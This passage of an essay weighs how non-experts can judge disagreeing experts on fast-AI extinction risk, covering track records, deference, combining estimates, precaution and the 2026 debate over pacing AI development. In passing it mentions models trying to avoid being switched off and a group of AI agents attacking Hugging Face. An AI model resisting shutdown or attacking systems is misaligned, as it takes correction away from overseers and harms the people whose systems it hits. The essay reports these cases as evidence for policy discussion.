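A degree or a prize means that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and knows its accepted facts. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement, which raises the same problem of independence. Viktor's prize is good evidence that he understands how models learn, but not that he knows what governments would do in a crisis. The safety researchers who praise Rosa share her assumptions, so their praise is weaker evidence than it seems.

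Credentials also tend to be a poor guide in long-running disputes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has proposed ranking speakers by their credentials, from an undergraduate degree up to major research awards. Levy replies that long-running disputes have people near the top on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, publicly supported climate scepticism. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about AI. Asking other experts to rate Rosa and Viktor doesn't solve the problem, because you then need to know which raters to trust.

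A lack of relevant credentials can still be a reason to doubt a claim about one part of the question. If Rosa has never worked with hardware, her figure for a future chip's speed deserves little weight until a chip engineer confirms it.

### Interests and biases

Conflicts of interest are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find, and they can have large effects. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

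If only Viktor had something to gain, that would be a reason to lean towards Rosa. But she would lose her job if everyone decided that fast AI was harmless. When both speakers have a stake, this evidence helps only if one stake is clearly larger. It is probably more useful to notice when someone speaks against their own interest. A safety researcher who calls a popular fear mistaken, or a shareholder who calls the company's product dangerous, has given up something to say it. (The shareholder's warning is a little less impressive if it also advertises how powerful the product is.)

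Funding can also distort a debate even when nobody lies. Levy describes how the tobacco industry paid for research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Those causes were real but very rare, and the research gave the public a false picture of what mattered. Similarly, an AI company could fund honest studies of bottlenecks, or a worried donor could fund honest studies of misbehaving models. A listener could not detect the distortion by checking each study for errors.

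### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. When a question that only experts could answer becomes one that anyone can check, a novice can judge the experts' answers without understanding their method. Success is most impressive when the question had many possible answers, as in landing a spacecraft on the moon, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. People with proven records can also vouch for others, such as the students they trained.

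Nobody has a record of this kind on extinction from fast AI, but Rosa and Viktor have records on parts of the question. Each got one prediction right and one wrong. Her success and his failure both concern what AI can do, which is a reason to trust her more than him on how soon human-level AI will arrive. The blackout she predicted didn't happen, which is a reason to doubt her on how quickly abilities turn into disasters. Four predictions can't support much more than that. Garfinkel had more material when he studied Yudkowsky's old forecasts, and he still couldn't establish how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

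Short track records are also mostly luck. If 100 commentators each answer five yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, about three will get all five right, and the media will interview those three.

Huang shows in *Track Records* that relying on people with good track records too early can leave a whole community worse off. In her computer model, scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each flips it once per round and updates their beliefs, some more carefully than others. They also move towards the average view of the colleagues who have predicted the flips best so far. Even though everyone can see everyone's accurate record, the scientists end up less accurate on average than scientists who ignore each other. The most respected scientists are also much less likely to be the most accurate.

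In the first few rounds of coin flips, some scientists have good forecasting records by luck. Others copy them, and their mistakes spread. Soon everyone holds nearly the same view, so no one can tell from later flips who is better. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 72% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than a forecast of 70%.

The scientists in Huang's model became much more accurate when they ignored each other for 50 rounds before consulting the best performers. Having half of them choose their advisers at random also helped, but less. Huang mentions a similar model with more encouraging results, in which scientists change advisers slowly. These models concern researchers who gather evidence as well as take advice, so they don't show that an outsider should ignore track records. They do show that a field's most admired people may owe their position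 to a few early successes, and the study of AI risk is a young field with very few scored predictions.

### Does using the five tests take an expert?

The five kinds of evidence don't settle whether to believe Rosa or Viktor, and Goldman doesn't say how to combine them. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, suggest that his basic idea is to accept whoever is unlikely to be biased and scores higher on the other four. That works only if the scores all favor the same person. They also object that this approach assumes competent, unbiased listeners. Research by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggests that people use similar tests in everyday life, but also judge a message by how well it fits what they already believe. Someone who already fears AI will probably think Rosa's rebuttals are better.

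Levy's deeper objection is that applying these tests well in a hard case takes expertise that the novice lacks. You need to know the field to judge whether a rebuttal is any good, whether the field's members rely on each other too much, whether a grant has corrupted someone's judgment, and whether past successes are relevant. Levy thinks a novice who chooses between experts is doing much the same thing as an epistemic trespasser, and is at least as unreliable.

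In his view, people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a particular television channel will trust its guests. Both check credentials, but checking harder wouldn't help the one who trusted the wrong source to begin with. He also argues that the tests disappoint because the disputes that remain are the ones they can't settle. If an easily read track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it.

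This objection is strong when applied to Rosa and Viktor as whole people, but weaker when applied to their individual claims. Levy mostly discusses cases like climate change, where there is so much technical evidence that a novice can do little except trust the right institutions. There is no settled body of evidence of that size on fast AI, and some crucial steps in the arguments need only arithmetic. A listener who notices that Rosa has ignored the waiting time in experiments is barely trespassing, if at all. But the objection still applies to claims about the aims of future AI, where a confident novice is likely to mistake a vivid story for a good argument.

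He proposes improving the signals people rely on, so that reliable sources are easier to find, rather than training novices to judge better. For AI, independent investigations of incidents might do this. They would give people who trust neither the companies nor the companies' critics another source to trust.

### How much should you defer?

Deference means adopting another person's judgement, or moving towards it, because it is theirs. Some people think nearly everyone should defer much more. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of anyone else who is equally well placed to judge.

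His main argument starts with two equally good judges of trees. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam knows everything the onlooker knows about who is more reliable, so he should say 60% too. If he then moves back towards 80% because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% was already based on them.

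Averaging also cancels out mistakes. If people's errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the average of 100 guesses will typically be ten times closer to the truth than one guess. Where others are much better judges than you are, Lewis thinks you should adopt their view rather than average it with yours, just as you would trust an atomic clock over a sundial.

He turns this into a rule that we should find the group of people most likely to know the answer, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Under this rule, neither Rosa nor Viktor is justified in being confident about fast AI, because the people who have studied the question disagree widely and neither of the two is obviously the better judge. Nor is a listener justified in siding firmly with one of them after six months of reading.

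Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that people should spend most of their time on the question itself and less on who is qualified to answer it. He thinks modesty ignores evidence. If you are modest, you note only that you believe your reasoning is good, observe that cranks believe the same of theirs, and conclude that you are probably no more reliable than they are. But you may know much more than that about how you reason, and a good reasoner uses everything they know. Modest reasoning would also imply that there is about a one in three chance you are asleep now, because people spend a third of their lives asleep and dreamers usually think they are awake.

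He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, when most of the world does. When he put this to someone defending modesty, they replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that anyone who makes one such exception is using their own judgement about when to defer, so they can't object when he does the same.

The example counts against giving every person an equal vote, which Lewis doesn't propose. He discounts the number of believers because most of them didn't reach their belief independently, gives more weight to better-informed people, and arrives at a probability of about 10% that God exists. But he has to decide which opinions are independent and who is well informed, and he admits that this starts to look like judging the question directly. So both of them rely on their own judgement at some point.

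Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about how often people can tell that they know better. Lewis thinks that even gifted contrarians are wrong more often than right when they reject a consensus. Yudkowsky says he hasn't seen modest people outperform anyone. Neither offers a count, so this part of the dispute rests on impressions. Yudkowsky does grant that sloppy thinkers find what they look for, and *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the same book, warns that they will conclude that a field is broken whether or not it is. He has also learned to defer to particular people. A colleague once disagreed with him about how to teach a course, and he spent two months on his own plan before it failed. After that he hesitated to overrule her.

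### Whose opinion counts?

Before deferring, you have to choose whom to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who asks whether a bomb could ever be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. In hindsight the question was about physics, even though it sounded like one about explosives.

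A non-expert who defers to experts on AI risk can still end up with almost any estimate, because the answer depends almost entirely on which group they choose. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction well below 1%, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leaders put it above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

Lewis suggests two ways to judge such cases. The first is to see whether one group persuades the other when they talk. If explosives specialists who met the physicists came away agreeing with them, that would be a reason to trust the physicists. The second is to see whether a third party with access to both groups has sided with one, as the American and German governments did when they took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously. The 2023 collaboration on AI was almost exactly the first kind of test, but it didn't settle the question because neither side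 changed its views much.

The other suggestion, which is more helpful here, is to work out for yourself how the parts of a question fit together and then defer on each part to whoever knows most about it. Astronomers were once sceptical about space travel. They agreed with rocket engineers about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they didn't know whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. Somebody who deferred to astronomers on the whole question would have gone wrong, but could have avoided the mistake by asking them about the acceleration and the engineers about the engine.

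### Combining different estimates

Suppose you give equal weight to three people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, 5% and 50%. You can combine their estimates into one in several ways.

- **The mean** is (0.5 + 5 + 50)/3 = 18.5%.
- **The median** is the middle estimate, 5%.
- **The geometric mean of the odds** takes more steps. Convert each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen, which gives 0.00503, 0.0526 and 1. Multiply them, take the cube root to get 0.064, and convert back: 0.064/1.064 ≈ 6%.

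The same three opinions can support a headline figure of 5% or 18.5%, depending on the method. Changing who is in the group shows what affects each method's result.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 5%, 50% | 18.5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 0.005%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 0.5%, 5%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 31.1% | 50% | 16.1% |

In the middle row, the sceptic has become a hundred times more confident that nothing will go wrong. The mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of the odds falls by three quarters. The bottom row shows the guru problem again. The most worried person has brought two friends who repeat whatever she says, and the median rises from 5% to 50% although nobody has learned anything.

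The mean is the right choice if you think that one of the three people has the correct probability and you have no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds is better if you think that all three are imperfect readings of the same evidence, each wrong by some factor. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which isn't true if you use the mean. But one tiny probability can greatly lower the combined odds, and few people have good grounds for stating one. With only three opinions this far apart, it is better to report all three than to argue about the best average.

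Lewis also warns that people who have already deferred to others distort the average of a group's views. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. Their views average 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam and reports that figure instead, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, one for how likely the claim looks to you and one for what you believe after taking account of other people's views. The first is usually the one to publish.

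### Weighting advisers by a test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight advisers by how well they do on a test. Volcanologists have used it to judge the danger from an erupting volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. It works in four steps:

1. The organisers write test questions on the subject whose answers they know and the advisers don't.
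2. For each question, every adviser gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The organisers score each adviser on calibration and on how narrow the ranges are. If someone's ranges contain the truth for only 10 of 20 questions, the score for calibration is close to zero, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests.
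4. They multiply the two scores to get each adviser's weight, usually ignore anyone whose calibration is too poor, and take a weighted average of the answers to the real questions.

Fame and confidence earn nothing in this system, and someone who gives very wide ranges to be safe earns little. But the method can only be as good as its test questions. A quiz on the history of AI would mostly measure memory. Better questions for fast AI would concern the same causes as the real one, and the organisers would use results that nobody had published yet. They might ask:

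- how many tokens a second a new chip produces when it runs a particular model
- how much sooner a laboratory finished its projects after it began using AI agents
- in what share of trials a particular model tried to avoid being switched off
- how many days passed between a warning about a software flaw and the moment half the affected computers had the fix

Each question tests only one part of the subject, and no question can test predictions about extinction itself. An engineer who does well on the chip question deserves more trust about how fast an AI would run, but not about what goals it would pursue. The question about avoiding shutdown covers present models, so a good score on it is only weak evidence that someone can predict what a much more capable model would do.

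Weighting advisers by their test results also helps less than one might hope when their estimates are far apart. Suppose three advisers give estimates of 0.5%, 5% and 50%, and the test gives them weights of 30%, 60% and 10%. The weighted average is about 8%, and more than half of it comes from the 50% estimate, even though that adviser did worst on the test.

### A procedure for readers

Someone with a few evenings to spare can combine the parts of these methods that work.

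1. **Split the claim.** Ask Rosa and Viktor about each of the five parts of the fast-AI question separately. Each answer should assume that the earlier ones went the dangerous way.
2. **Defer where there is a record or a tested theory.** This covers the speed of current systems, the pace of laboratory biology and, less securely, what AI will soon be able to do. Take the specialists' answers, even if you find Rosa or Viktor more impressive.
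3. **Examine the arguments everywhere else.** Write down the premises, find the one that does most of the work, and look up the best reply to it. Count independent lines of reasoning rather than signatures.
4. **Give a range for each part, and multiply.** Keep your own view separate from the one you hold after deferring.

Here is how the last step might look. The figures are invented except for the 90%, which is roughly the probability that both sides in the 2023 collaboration gave to a similar milestone being reached by 2100.

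| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds human-level AI this century | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| It runs far faster than people | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| The speed lets it do catastrophic harm | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| It aims at something harmful | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 0.02% | 2% | 37% |

The bottom row exaggerates the uncertainty, because you are unlikely to be too low on all five parts at once. If your errors on the parts are independent, a more reasonable range is about 0.2% to 10%. (This comes from measuring how far each low or high figure is from the middle one on a logarithmic scale, squaring those distances, adding them up and taking the square root.) The errors probably aren't fully independent, since someone who is pessimistic about one part tends to be pessimistic about the others, so the range should be somewhat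 wider.

A reader with these figures could say that the risk looks like roughly 2%, and that anything from a fraction of a percent to well over 10% is defensible. The reader could also say that the biggest source of doubt is what the AI would aim at, because the high figure there is twelve times the low one. A good argument about those aims might narrow the range, which reading more about chips would hardly do.

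## Should people act before the experts agree?

Someone can think that a catastrophe from fast AI is unlikely and still support precautions against it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. Whether to take precautions depends on the evidence for the risk and also on how much harm would come from taking them needlessly or from lacking them when they were needed.

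### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let *p* now stand for the probability of the catastrophe, *L* for the loss that a precaution would avert, and *C* for what the precaution costs. It is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would avert is worth taking at any probability above 1%. The table applies the rule to three advisers who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, 5% and 50%.

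| Cost, as a share of the loss averted | Adviser at 0.5% | Adviser at 5% | Adviser at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | For | For | For |
| 1% | Against | For | For |
| 10% | Against | Against | For |

The two more worried advisers' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten, but both support the measure, which is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. Only the adviser who puts the risk at 0.5% opposes it. To persuade her, the others would just have to convince her that the risk is above 1%.

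Whether to take the measure that costs 10% depends on how much you trust each of the three advisers. If you trust them equally, their average estimate is 18.5% and the measure is worth taking. If you weight them by their test results, as in the earlier example, the average is about 8% and it isn't worth taking.

*L* includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a measure costs 1% of the total loss but would prevent only one catastrophe in ten. Then *C*/*L* is 10%, and the adviser at 5% would now oppose it. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about a policy because one doubts it would work.

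The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues similarly in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that if 30% of experts say your aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't ignore the warning just because they disagree. That is clearly right for a passenger, who loses little by staying on the ground. People could lose far more by holding back AI, so the comparison is a much stronger argument for precautions with small downsides than for those with large ones.

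### Karnofsky's reasons for not waiting

In his 2021 essay, Karnofsky put the chance of AI powerful enough to transform the world at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He knew that most readers would hesitate to act on this without a consensus of experts, and he set out their reaction in five steps:

1. This is all too wild.
2. People who claim to live in the most important century are probably deluding themselves.
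3. I don't trust myself to judge the arguments.
4. The people who discuss them are a small, insular group who are too much alike.
5. So call me back when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus, as they have on climate change.

Karnofsky has some sympathy with the first four steps. He gives three reasons for rejecting the fifth.

Karnofsky's first reason is that time may be short. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist yet, it would be a terrible idea to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions. A sceptic can object that this comparison uses a danger that turned out to be real, but even a modest chance that powerful AI is coming soon can justify cheap measures. Events since 2021 also support Karnofsky. Each group of forecasters that 80,000 Hours reviewed had moved its forecasts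 earlier, and the experts still don't agree, though a third of the time between 2021 and 2036 has passed.

He also argues that publicity brings out rebuttals. He and his colleagues first looked for flaws by talking to AI researchers and economists, but their own arguments were too vague to refute. So they published detailed technical reports and commissioned outside reviews, which he thinks the arguments survived. Perhaps the people with the best counterarguments found the idea too silly to answer. If so, the way to hear from them is to make the idea more influential. This has partly worked, because Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor have since published long replies to warnings about AI. But the argument only supports publishing and examining a claim, not restricting AI because of it. Reviews commissioned by the claim's supporters also don't fully answer the worry that the group is insular.

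Finally, Karnofsky argues that if everyone ignored new ideas until experts agreed on them, it's hard to see how even a true one could gain acceptance. He would rather run some risk of deluding himself than miss something very important. He is right that somebody has to take unproven ideas seriously, but most fringe ideas are false, and a few people can investigate one without everyone else acting on it. His safeguard is to look hard for flaws first, and to dismiss the idea only if he finds something worse than a lack of consensus. That works for people who can judge the arguments. For the reader who admitted at step 3 that he can't judge them, failing to find a flaw is very weak evidence that the idea is true.

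Simon and Vasco wrote *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* for a 2022 contest, aiming to criticise Karnofsky's essay. They fitted curves to the three reports behind the essay that gave numerical forecasts. The curves put the chance of transformative AI at 8–25% by 2036 and 18–80% by 2100, which is consistent with Karnofsky's figures. The range for 2060 was 11–42%, a little below his 50%, but Simon and Vasco still found his forecast reasonable.

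They worried that forecasts of powerful AI arriving soon could start a race, in which companies and governments rush to build it first and spend less on safety, but they didn't try to rebut Karnofsky's three reasons. They thought his essay was unlikely to start a race, because his middle date of 2060 was later than the 2055 that Metaculus users expected at the time. That is less reassuring now that many forecasts are much shorter. The risk of a race is also a problem for his argument about publicity, since a warning that attracts critics can attract competitors too.

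### The case against acting on a dire story

The weakness of the rule about cost and loss is that it recommends acting on almost any story if the loss is big enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and hardly anyone can prove that a frightening story is less likely than that. Different stories also require opposite precautions. One person says that fast AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it, and another says that without fast AI nobody will be able to stop an engineered plague. People can't use the rule to choose between these stories without good grounds for the probabilities.

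Defenders of precaution can answer that 5%, the median risk estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, is far higher than one in a million. This is a good reply to the comparison with far-fetched stories. It helps less in deciding on a measure that is worth taking if the risk is 5% but not if it is 2%, because changes in the survey's wording alone shifted the answers by more than that difference.

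Precautions can also do harm. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine, more people will die if it is slowed down. A government with enough power to stop AI development could also misuse that power. In an interview described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen said that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. Decisions about precautions should take such side effects into account. A slowdown that cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of an equally terrible war by one point has no net benefit, even if it is free.

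Another objection applies specifically to government action. A private person can act on a hunch, but a government imposes its decisions on people who disagree, so it owes them reasons they can check. Narayanan and Kapoor think unsupported probabilities of extinction don't meet this standard. Their objection is strong against a ban on building AI, but much weaker against a law that makes companies disclose accidents or let outsiders test their models, because such a law would produce the evidence citizens are entitled to ask for.

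### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that governments try above all to reduce uncertainty and to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience into four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity that good defences need
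- doing things that would help however AI develops
- taking steps that make sense if people remain in control of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. It requires better everyday policymaking, which is slow, and politicians find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than changes to society as a whole. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to end up taking drastic measures that cost more and work less well.

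Many resilience measures easily pass the cost-and-loss rule. Faster software repairs and better monitoring for new diseases would be useful against human attackers even if fast AI never arrived. A critic can reject Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI and still accept their advice, and *AI is not normal technology* comes close to doing so. It argues that because AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down work on defences.

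Resilience would be hard to achieve against very fast AI. Recovering from harm takes time, so the defences would have to be in place beforehand and work automatically, like the trading pause in the 2010 flash crash. Recovery from extinction is also impossible, so resilience is attractive to someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, but someone who puts it at 50% would reasonably want much more.

### Does uncertainty mean we are safe?

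Cowen argues that nobody can know enough to justify great worry. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that no one at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era foresaw the consequences. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks people who dwell on the future become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could end than how it could hold together. He still supports work on alignment (getting AI to do what people want) and has funded some of it.

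Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy in the title is to argue that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. Imagine that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and nobody would find that comforting. Alexander then considers three arguments that Cowen might have in mind:

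- **Inventions hardly ever kill everyone.** About a hundred major inventions have failed to wipe out humanity, so perhaps AI will too. But Alexander could also count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.
- **Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.** If there are a hundred, each might seem to have a 1% chance. But they aren't equally likely, and anyone could make extinction look safer by inventing more of them.
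- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and it did spread.

Alexander is right that ignorance isn't a reason to feel safe, but his way of handling ignorance also has problems. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose AI will either kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or serve them. Giving each outcome a 50% chance adds up to 150%, when the total should be 100%. So ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or a low probability. Alexander's estimate of 33% needs evidence just as much as Cowen's claim that extinction is a "distant possibility".

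Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander's three versions leave out. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the calm decades Americans are used to will end anyway, that China might build AI if the United States doesn't, and that AI could help with other existential risks. This is a strong argument against trying to stop AI because it points to risks in stopping, but it gives less guidance on how fast to go. Cowen also wrote that he saw no prospect of international cooperation, but the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

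### The argument over pace in 2026

By September 2026, the head of a leading AI company was arguing that the industry should slow down. Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He called for "pacing the frontier", linking to a public letter of that name, in three steps:

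1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time weren't capable enough for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the same delay would prevent more harm now than in 2023, so the case for it could be stronger even if the probability of catastrophe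 is the same.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, according to Alberto Romero's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. US President Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

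Trump has also argued that strict rules would let China catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower United States would give them less to learn from. The article predicts that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead without eliminating it. Holding finished models back for longer tests would probably leave the gap about the same. These rough estimates suggest that a modest slowdown would reduce the lead less than Trump fears.

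A slowdown also needs some way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, his proposal came as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research alarmed many people in the industry. Companies would agree not to pass a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, where lower is better. (Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures are presumably on some other scale.)

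Pachocki did not name a first threshold, and he concedes that perplexity doesn't directly measure how well a model does the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure speed, so a company could run the same model a hundred times faster and its score would stay the same.

On November 30, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposal calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. He still thinks a complete pause would be neither possible nor desirable. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model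 could help build its successors.

That wait would matter for fast AI because faster thinking couldn't shorten it. If each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait between generations would allow at most about six generations a year. The wait wouldn't stop a single dangerous model from acting quickly, though, and it wouldn't apply to models that fell below the law's definition of powerful.

Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. Waiting 14 days rather than 60 to 90 makes sense for a company acting alone, because it bears all the losses from waiting while its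 rivals can use the time to overtake it. That is a good argument for a law, but Amodei has an interest in such a law because it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports the opposite complaint, from safety experts who say the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

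In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei's only objection to a pause is that China might get ahead, he should say yes. If he would still say no, he must think either that the danger is small enough to manage or that the benefits of AI are worth the danger, and other people could then examine his reasons.

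### What could create expertise?

Some precautions would also help to show who is right. Four of these look promising, and people have started on all of them.

Forecasters can register predictions in advance, as they still do on Metaculus and did in the 2022 tournament, where 38 questions have been scored so far. But a poor definition can make the result less useful. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus's definition of AGI requires skill at robotics but doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. Amodei's warning about the internet could become a very useful test, since the 6 to 12 months he gave end between March and September 2027. Nobody can score it yet, because he said only that such a group of agents *could* be capable of the attack. He and his critics could agree now on a simulated network and on what the agents would have to do to it by a set date.

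Companies can report incidents. Outsiders have learned the most so far from investigations of the Hugging Face attack, but those followed one unusually public event. California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect how other governments regulate AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another of its own, and he fears that a company could satisfy the law with a document that doesn't describe how it really works. He also says that companies' published risk reports often contain alarming or embarrassing facts, so even imperfect disclosure has been worth having.

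Outside evaluators can watch development as it happens. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that evaluators could check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and *AI #197*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, says that OpenAI is allowing at least some form of this. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company gives evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Access matters for expertise as well as safety, because someone who sees only finished models can learn how they behave but needs to see the training to find out why.

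Standing scientific panels can bring the evidence together, as the International AI Safety Report already does. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending policies. A panel that publishes only what all its members accept will say little about fast AI. The UN's climate panel did something more useful in its early reports by including projections of warming that others could check for accuracy. The AI panel could do the same by publishing each member's dated forecasts, especially where members disagree.
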